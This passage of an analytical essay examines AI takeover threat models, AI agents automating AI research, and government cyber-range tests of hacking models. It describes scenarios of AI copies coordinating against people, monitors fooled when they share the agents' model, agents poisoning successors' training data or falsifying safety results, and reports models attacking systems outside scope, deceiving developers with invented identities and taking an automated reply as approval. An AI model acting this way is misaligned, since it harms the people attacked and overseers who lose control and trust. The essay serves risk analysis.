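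Under this plan, people and machines would do the physical work, which answers the objection that software can't hurt anybody without a body. The plan is weaker on how long this would take, because a factory needs suppliers, electricity and permits, and takes months or years to build however many engineers work on the design. Karnofsky's scenario allows for this delay by having people do most of the work themselves. AI labour is profitable, so they put it into companies, vehicles and perhaps weapons before anything goes wrong.

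He also considers a world that deliberately limits the number of AI systems. Such a world would be full of spare computers, or "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", as the researcher Carl Shulman put it. One escaped system could rent or steal computing power with little competition. But computing power is in use at present. According to a May 2026 estimate summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing to produce them. An escaped system would have to outbid paying customers or steal from owners who want their machines back.

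A population of AI workers would also give its owners power if it stayed obedient. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a future that Anthropic considers possible, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A government or company with that kind of workforce would no longer need the cooperation of thousands of employees, any of whom might refuse an order or talk to a journalist. Karnofsky's essay is about AI systems that turn on everyone, but his estimate of how many there could be also applies if they work for a few people.

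### Would the copies act together?

Copies of one model begin with the same weights, so they have whatever inclinations training gave that model, but they may still want different outcomes. If each copy wants to complete its own task or get a reward for itself, the copies are like employees competing for one bonus. They share a goal only if they care about some state of the world more than about their own part in it. Even then, they could disagree about how to achieve it, because they receive different instructions and information.

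One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could overpower everyone. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power won't help if AI systems collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate. This is true, but whether they would coordinate against humans is the point in dispute. Rival systems might differ from one another as much as they differ from us, and some might do better by siding with people. Karnofsky's argument is more convincing when most of the world's AI workers are copies of one model, since models from different companies would probably have less in common.

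Coordination takes time even when everyone agrees. Among 160,000 copies there are about 13 billion pairs, so they can't all talk to one another. Human organisations solve this with managers and departments, which take up much of their time. AI copies might need less of this structure, because they have the same skills and can exchange long documents in seconds. An owner could also duplicate a copy halfway through a project, and both versions would have the same record of the work so far. Karnofsky gives few details beyond suggesting that AI systems could email each other. OpenAI's agents have already coordinated without permission, during the Hugging Face break-in.

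Keeping a plan secret would be harder. If each of 160,000 copies had a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving the plan away each day, the chance that at least one would do so on a given day would be about 80%. More reliable copies could keep a secret for longer, but adding copies makes secrecy harder.

Karnofsky expects scattered incidents in which AI systems cause trouble, but he doubts that these would make people stop using AI. He points out that revolutions also have warning signs, and that people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win.

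OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in gives Karnofsky some support, because the company took the danger seriously and still kept most of its computers busy with AI research. For two weeks it paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for deployment, while some other work resumed under stronger controls. In August it restricted use of its model Astra because of the model's possible hacking ability. The following week, Astra-class models used 59.2% less computing in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, but other models used about 85% of the computing this freed.

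Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose n copies each estimate something and pool their answers, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ. Their combined estimate is only as good as one from

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten experts. This limits a population that must decide whether a plan will work or whether a human ally can be trusted. It matters much less when the copies do separate jobs, such as writing a thousand different programs. Correlated mistakes would also help defenders, because a trick that fools one copy would probably fool most of the others.

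### The people who pay for the computers

Someone has to pay for the computing each copy uses. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI computing a day at the prices customers pay, or more than $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. A population of copies would therefore have to do work worth its computing costs, unless it could hide those costs in an owner's budget. An AI system could avoid depending on an owner by paying for its own computing, but it would have to find customers first.

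Owners can also watch what their agents do. Mint reports that an online monitor checks every action by the agents on Anthropic's platform before it takes effect. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases.

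Karnofsky's scenario of copies that only pretend to work for a company would be hard to carry out under that much monitoring. But software does nearly all of the checking. If the monitors and the agents were copies of the same model, and that model had a goal of its own, the monitors might not stop the agents. Using a different, well-tested model as the monitor would make the plot harder, because the copies would have to win it over or deceive it.

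### Does more AI labour mean more output?

Karnofsky's copies become powerful by producing things that other people want. The best field evidence on whether AI labour does this comes from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same calendar week a year earlier, which avoids counting private AI users as non-users.

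They looked at three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents complete an assigned task without supervision. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to about 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to about 180%. But the gains were much smaller closer to the finished product:

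| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

So developers produced about 17 times as much code and released 30% more software. The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is that people still have to review the changes and prepare the releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights,

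output = (½ × AI^(−3) + ½ × human^(−3))^(−1/3)

If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the AI input raises output to about 1.21, and an unlimited amount raises it only to about 1.26.

Consumers limited the gains further. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined and barely changed in the fourth. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. More of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience, but the data can't show whether this was because the apps were poor or because people need time to discover them.

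Other research also finds a large gap between the share of work AI does and how much it raises output. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimated from more than 30 million commits that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, but it had raised quarterly output by only 3.6%, according to the abstract of the paper's data set. The gains may be larger inside AI companies. Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reporting on a METR assessment from November 2026. But the company's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate.

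These results suggest that running more copies of today's agents would not be enough to create a virtual economy. Anthropic describes a future in which 100 people do the work of 10,000, which would be possible only if people were needed for no more than about 1% of the work. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

The results are less informative about the systems Karnofsky had in mind. His AI workers could write and review code and manage releases, so they would remove the bottlenecks that Demirer and colleagues found within software companies. The study also leaves out software that firms build for their own use and measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. Its estimates come from one industry and from tools that need human help.

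A large population of AI workers could plausibly become very rich, but its income would grow much more slowly than its numbers. The workers would still need customers, and they could make a million apps that nobody wants. Thousands of equally good AI traders would compete away much of one another's profit. AI workers would probably earn more where there is a lot of unmet demand, such as for new medicines, but developing those also requires laboratories, clinical trials and regulatory approval.

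## AI agents that do AI research inside the companies that build them

Unlike AI workers in most businesses, agents that do AI research for an AI company don't need customers before they can gain much money or influence, because their product is the next AI model, which the company itself uses. They can affect that model without leaving the company's computers. Good work gets the company a more capable model sooner, but if the agents work badly or pursue goals of their own, the faults may end up in a model that millions of people use.

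### What the agents are good at

Research agents do best when they can check a result quickly and easily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on each new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to speed the code up as much as it can. The faster version must still pass the tests that the original passed. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result doesn't imply a 52-fold speedup in real training runs. The comparison with people still suggests that the model has superhuman skill at this task.

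An agent can make progress on such a task by trial and error. It changes a line of code, times the result and keeps the change if it helps. A researcher who chooses what to work on for the next six months gets no such feedback until most of that time has passed.

Anthropic tested a smaller kind of judgement, the choice of the next step. It found 129 moments in real working sessions when a researcher had made a poor choice. It gave models only the record up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion of the best model from November 2025 in 51% of cases, and that of Mythos Preview in 64%. But this sample favoured the models, because it included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's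 next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Mythos Preview may therefore be good at correcting a researcher's mistakes but still choose worse than a researcher whose work is going well.

Agents have also run a whole project. In April 2026 Anthropic had them study how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000, or less than $25 an hour. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

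Agents have done worse without a score to aim at. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often this would happen, but they suggest that an agent can carry out every step of a project and still fail to produce research an expert would accept.

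### What the agents can reach

These agents have unusually sensitive access for systems that still make such mistakes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states that in February the company was using Claude Opus 4.6 in research, model training, security and deployment safeguards, with and without a human operator.

When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. An agent with this kind of access can inspect training runs and may be able to change them.

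Some roles may also require access to model weights. For example, an agent working to reduce the cost of running a model has to load the model. A company that followed the principle of least privilege would give access to the weights only to agents that need it. The principle is harder to apply to debugging, because nobody knows in advance which permissions the agent will need to find the fault.

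### The steps in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a detailed scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain that uses each of its models to help build the next one. Its agents speed up algorithmic progress, the discovery of better methods for training and running AI. At the start of the scenario, better methods account for about half of AI progress, and more computing power accounts for the rest.

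| Date in the scenario | What the best AI can do | Speed of algorithmic progress | Power this gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help researchers, mainly with code | 1.5 times normal | The company's staff get more done |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder: do the best human coder's job faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | 4 times | The company no longer depends on its programmers, and the AI writes the code that trains its successors |
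| September 2027 | Superhuman researcher: do AI research better than any person | About 50 times | The AI designs its successor, including the successor's goals |

OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of the superhuman coder, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed, equivalent to 1.5 million excellent programmers. Yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because the copies still have to wait for experiments that take a lot of computing, and being good at coding doesn't make them good at choosing which experiments to run.

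The superhuman researcher, Agent-4, removes the second of these limits, and by then people can barely follow the work. Agent-4 doesn't need to break into anything to gain its most important power, because OpenBrain gave it the job of designing the next model. Training has given it goals that differ from the company's, and it plans to use that job to make the next model loyal to itself. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, whose successors eventually wipe out humanity.

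AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, has a superhuman coder appear 23 months later, in March 2027. In early 2026, its authors graded its predictions for 2025. They found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the 23 months would become about 35, which would move the superhuman coder to around March 2028.

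### What the companies report

AI companies publish several measures of how much of their research AI now does:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code (Anthropic) | Lines added to the company's production code that it can attribute to Claude | Low single digits before February 2025; over 80% in May 2026 |
| Work that Claude "leads" (Anthropic) | AI research and development in which Claude does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | Under 1% in February 2026; 26% in August 2026 |
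| "Automated research intern" (OpenAI) | A system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | OpenAI declared the goal met in September 2026 |

All three are self-reported by companies that have a commercial interest in looking advanced, and the definitions matter a great deal. Anthropic's code figure is conservative in one respect, since the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include some that software generated automatically. But it measures quantity, which Anthropic acknowledges proves little. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

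The figure for work that Claude leads uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it leads the work. Mint reports that more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached at least AL3. Anthropic derived these figures from internal records such as Slack messages, so they depend partly on what its staff wrote down.

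Neither share shows how much faster the research goes. *When AI builds itself* points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process gains when one part speeds up. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If Claude instantly finished the 26% of work that it leads and everything else took as long as before, the research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be lower because people still have to supervise that work, or higher because Claude also speeds up many tasks that it doesn't lead.

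People's attention already limits how much AI agents do. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a study that Anthropic published in October 2026. The company's agents passed its human staff in total working time in March. Yet agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to give instructions, feedback or approval. The share of interactive sessions that people used to set up, direct and supervise AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

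### Has progress sped up?

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall range, which allows for more kinds of error, is 1.3 to 3.

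METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the change. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. It treated the staff's estimates of their own productivity as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the company.

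There are good reasons to be cautious about this estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, which are the tasks that research agents are best at improving. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look like an acceleration.

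Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions by saying the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, particularly for the 80% figure.

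The result can be compared with the scenario in *AI 2027*. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of that rise, AI added 0.72 to the original pace. If half of the original pace came from better methods, and AI sped up only those, methods were improving about 2.4 times as fast as before. In the scenario, OpenBrain passes that speed during 2026, so Anthropic was roughly on schedule. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, puts Anthropic several months ahead. Across METR's full range, the same calculation gives about 1.5 to 4.2 times, so the comparison is too rough to overturn the slower grade in the *AI 2027* team's review of its scenario.

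A doubling has a special meaning at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's safety policy sets a threshold with two conditions. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation is the cause, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs. By the time it crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

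In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic found no sustained doubling and judged itself still below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it. The disagreement is partly about the baseline, because the same progress could count as a doubling of one "fastest sustained rate" but fall short of doubling a higher one.

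The dispute also shows a weakness in Anthropic's earlier reasoning. In February the company rated the risk from automated research as very low and stressed that its best model was far from being able to fully automate the work. METR objected in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it. If METR's later estimate is even roughly right, research has now accelerated that much while people still direct it.

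AI research can speed up without continuing to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues argued in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. Suppose a better model speeds up research by 1%, the faster research improves the next model enough to add another 0.5%, and the model after that adds 0.25%. If the gains keep halving, the total approaches 2%. But if every gain leads to another at least as large, progress keeps accelerating without any extra help from people. Research could settle at twice its old pace even if the gains shrink in this way, so METR's estimate is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion.

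Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year. One year of noisy data isn't enough to tell whether the acceleration will compound. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in methods, computing or data over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in that conclusion.

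### Influence over the next models

An agent that writes training data, code or safety tests for a later model can change how that model behaves. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, describe several ways in which an agent with misaligned goals might use this position:

- It could hide dangerous knowledge or goals in the artificial training data that it generates for other models.
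- It could falsify the results of important safety experiments, or put bugs into the code to delay them.
- If its job is to judge other models' behaviour during training, it could fail to report harmful behaviour.

Half of the eight risk pathways in Anthropic's February report are of this kind. They require no superhuman skill, because the agent already has access that an outside attacker would have to gain. For example, an agent that prepares training data can corrupt it even if it is no more skilled than a mediocre employee.

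Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai and found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them. The rest would have got past both the company's engineers and the AI reviewer. The sample contains only bugs that people had already missed, so two-thirds is not the overall failure rate. But if honest mistakes can get past both kinds of review, some deliberate ones probably can too, especially if the agent knows what the reviewers look for.

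An agent can also influence its successors unintentionally. Anthropic's definition of sabotage includes cases where a model inadvertently alters the results of safety research. A model that selects training examples might favor text that resembles its own, and its successor would then learn the same habits, including any bad ones.

Controlling a successor is much harder than influencing it. To give the next model a particular goal, an agent would have to predict how training data would affect a model that doesn't exist yet. The goal would then have to survive further training and go unnoticed by testers. In *AI 2027*, only an AI that is already better at research than any person can do this. Today's agents could more easily weaken a safety test than build a loyal successor, but a weakened test might let through a model that acquired dangerous goals some other way.

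The agents' influence in practice depends on how closely people check their work. iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), which covers Anthropic's October study, reports that in some teams, reading everything from interactive sessions with Claude could take more than half the working week. People will therefore read only some of it, and the rest will be checked by software or not at all.

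Agents also do safety research. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work took up about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for all AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing used for AI-driven research and development, according to Mint. If that week was typical, agents devote a larger share of their computing to safety than the company as a whole does. This is good news if the agents are trustworthy, but if they aren't, they are already working on the research meant to expose them.

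Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers themselves understand how they train and test their models, and not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust that AI. They also want tools that detect when agents use large amounts of computing for unapproved purposes, such as an unauthorised training run. These measures are also meant to guard against human misuse, since a rogue employee could direct agents to do the same things.

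*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that capability tests alone can't show how quickly companies are losing the ability to oversee AI agents' research. It proposes tracking other measures, including the share of a company's research spending that goes to capital instead of labour, and whether oversight keeps up with the research.

### Faster growth in every other ability

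Research agents can also increase a company's power by making its models better at everything else, much as Bostrom's intelligence amplification would. A single improvement in training methods can make a general-purpose model better at finding software flaws, persuading people and designing experiments.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, because human research effort grows by less than 5% a year while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. It predicts the biggest gains in fields where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. Drug development and high-energy physics would speed up less, because their experiments are slow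 or expensive. If so, early transformative AI would become superhuman at software well before it could do much more than people can in a laboratory.

At first, the company would hold most of this power. METR's data included three internal models that were more capable than any Anthropic had released. A government that judges the company by its public products would therefore underestimate it. Clymer and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the American and British AI institutes tested models only before external release and had no way to assess models that companies used internally.

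Faster research also leaves less time to respond. If progress doubles in speed, a law that takes two years to pass has to deal with four years of change at the old pace. Companies face the same problem with their own safeguards, and may have to replace a test of a model's hacking ability soon after designing it.

The danger would be greater if agents could keep improving AI almost by themselves. Clymer and colleagues define the threshold as the point where AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, using less than 100 times the computing that leading developers spend on training and help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. A thief who stole such a system could then make it much more dangerous without recruiting talented researchers. Clymer and colleagues stress that AI may never reach this threshold. Anthropic's agents appear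 to be well short of it, since they still rely on many expert researchers and one of the world's biggest supplies of computing power.

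## Claude Mythos Preview in simulated network attacks

The agents that do AI research get their access from their employers, but an AI system that is good at hacking could also gain access that nobody gave it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with security weaknesses. An AI agent starts on the network with a goal, such as finding a protected file, and must plan and carry out the whole attack by itself.

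AISI also uses shorter exercises, in which the agent exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. But the exercises test one skill at a time, while an attack on a real company may take dozens of steps across many machines.

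### The Last Ones

The Last Ones range simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, so its seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

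In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the increase from the earlier version's three to six is weak evidence that the newer version is better. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 37% of such comparisons.

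The results on a second range, Cooling Tower, are better evidence. The range is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newer version was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The older version had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

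Long attacks require high reliability at every step. If each of the 32 steps has the same independent chance of success, p, the chance of completing the attack is p^32. Completing 30% of attempts requires p to be about 96.3%, and completing 60% requires about 98.4%. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability at each step can double the share of attempts completed.

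AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had access to them. The tests don't show that it could do the same to a well-run company. The agent began with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get. The range had no active defenders and little of the defensive software that companies often use, and the agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. Ten attempts on a simulation use only computing power, while one failed attempt on a real company may alert its security staff.

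The test may have understated the model's ability in one respect. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens could probably do better.

### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI also uses its shorter tasks to estimate a time horizon for hacking at an 80% success rate. It timed human experts on more than a third of these tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

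In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024. At the first rate, the horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year, and at the second about 5.9-fold. When any single model was left out, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's data on software tasks.

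Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025 with a 16-minute horizon, which would have reached only about 40 minutes by April 2026 if it had doubled every 4.7 months. In every attempt, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks that take a person eight hours or more, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI can't say exactly how far the two models exceeded the trends, because six tasks are too few for a precise horizon and the longest takes a person only 12 hours. AISI also did not know whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

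Other tests also show a jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some observers had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they were looking at results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Most of these tests measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack (an exploit). Epoch AI was much less sure how far Mythos Preview had advanced at finding flaws.

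### GPT-6 Astra and harder targets

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
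- The model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

The rating describes what Astra can do with suitable tools and access, not how likely an attack is. OpenAI based it partly on expert-led tests in which Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and, separately, gained full control of a well-protected operating system. Gooding explains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the experts checked the findings but could not suggest research ideas. Astra first broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but that copy lacked some of the public version's protections, which took Astra another 12 hours to defeat.

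Astra also got a perfect score on a public set of exploit-writing tasks, which is weaker evidence because the model might have seen these old flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Irregular, an outside company, found clearer limits. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but it did not succeed against any fully hardened target, the kind with the strongest protections. In a separate set of tasks, its improvement over Sol was very uneven. Its success rate at exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85%, but its score for evading detection was 52%, up from 51%. OpenAI's results don't strictly contradict Irregular's,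 because the targets and set-ups were different, but Irregular's results make it doubtful that Astra could reliably defeat the best-protected systems.

AISI meanwhile built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a small research company with strong security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Building it took five months, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 of its completed runs and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Astra models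 formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

Zero Energy still lacked some of the obstacles that a real attacker would face. Automated security software ran on the network, but no person or AI system responded to its alarms. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, as well as a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. A set-up error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The range also had no cloud services, which most real organisations depend on.

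The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Many organisations are not well protected, however, and Peter Haigh, an NCSC technology chief, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. He also thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

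### Attacks that nobody asked for

In all the range tests, people told the models to attack, so the results show what the models can do but not what they would do unasked. AISI studied that separately before Astra's release by giving models a security test inside a simulation and recording whether they also attacked software outside the scope of the test.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker slips malicious code into software that other people install. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

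These percentages reflect both how often each model tries to attack and how often its attempts succeed. The figures would look the same if Sol had tried as often as Astra but succeeded about a fifth as often. However, AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate, so greater skill probably does not fully explain the difference.

OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round:

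| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an attack outside the scope of the task | 29.2% of runs | 6.3% of runs |
| OpenAI: tried to break into surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task | 0% of tests | 56% of tests |
| OpenAI: serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks | 34 flags | 73 flags |

One possible explanation is that Astra learned to respect limits in situations like those in its training but didn't apply the lesson everywhere. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI strengthened its alignment training in response and designed the second test. It later revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to stress that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

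Forbidding internet access made such attacks much less common in an earlier AISI test that Gooding describes. Astra pursued them in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't address internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions forbade it. Even at the lower rate, 0.4%, a million runs would include 4,000 attacks. The rate in ordinary work is probably lower, because AISI chose difficult tasks that earlier attempts had failed to solve.

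Asking for permission was a less effective safeguard. Astra often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The main doubt about these results is that Astra often recognised signs of a simulation. It may have attacked because it thought nothing was real, in which case the 29.2% would overstate the danger outside simulations. AISI still considers similar behaviour possible there, and agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into real systems during tests.

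### What a successful intrusion provides

Hacking ability mainly gives control of computers, and how much control depends on the flaw. Irregular reports that Astra found a flaw in a widely used database system that let it run commands with the server's own privileges and reach the data there. A mobile phone flaw gave less control, only letting an app that could already read text messages change or delete them. A browser flaw would not have allowed a complete break-in under normal settings, because the attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past the browser's other defences.

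Stolen credentials can be more useful to an intruder than the first computer they break into, because the credentials let them log in elsewhere as a legitimate user. An intruder can also use a captured machine's computing power, but this is less useful to an AI system trying to run copies of itself, since most office computers lack the chips that large models need.

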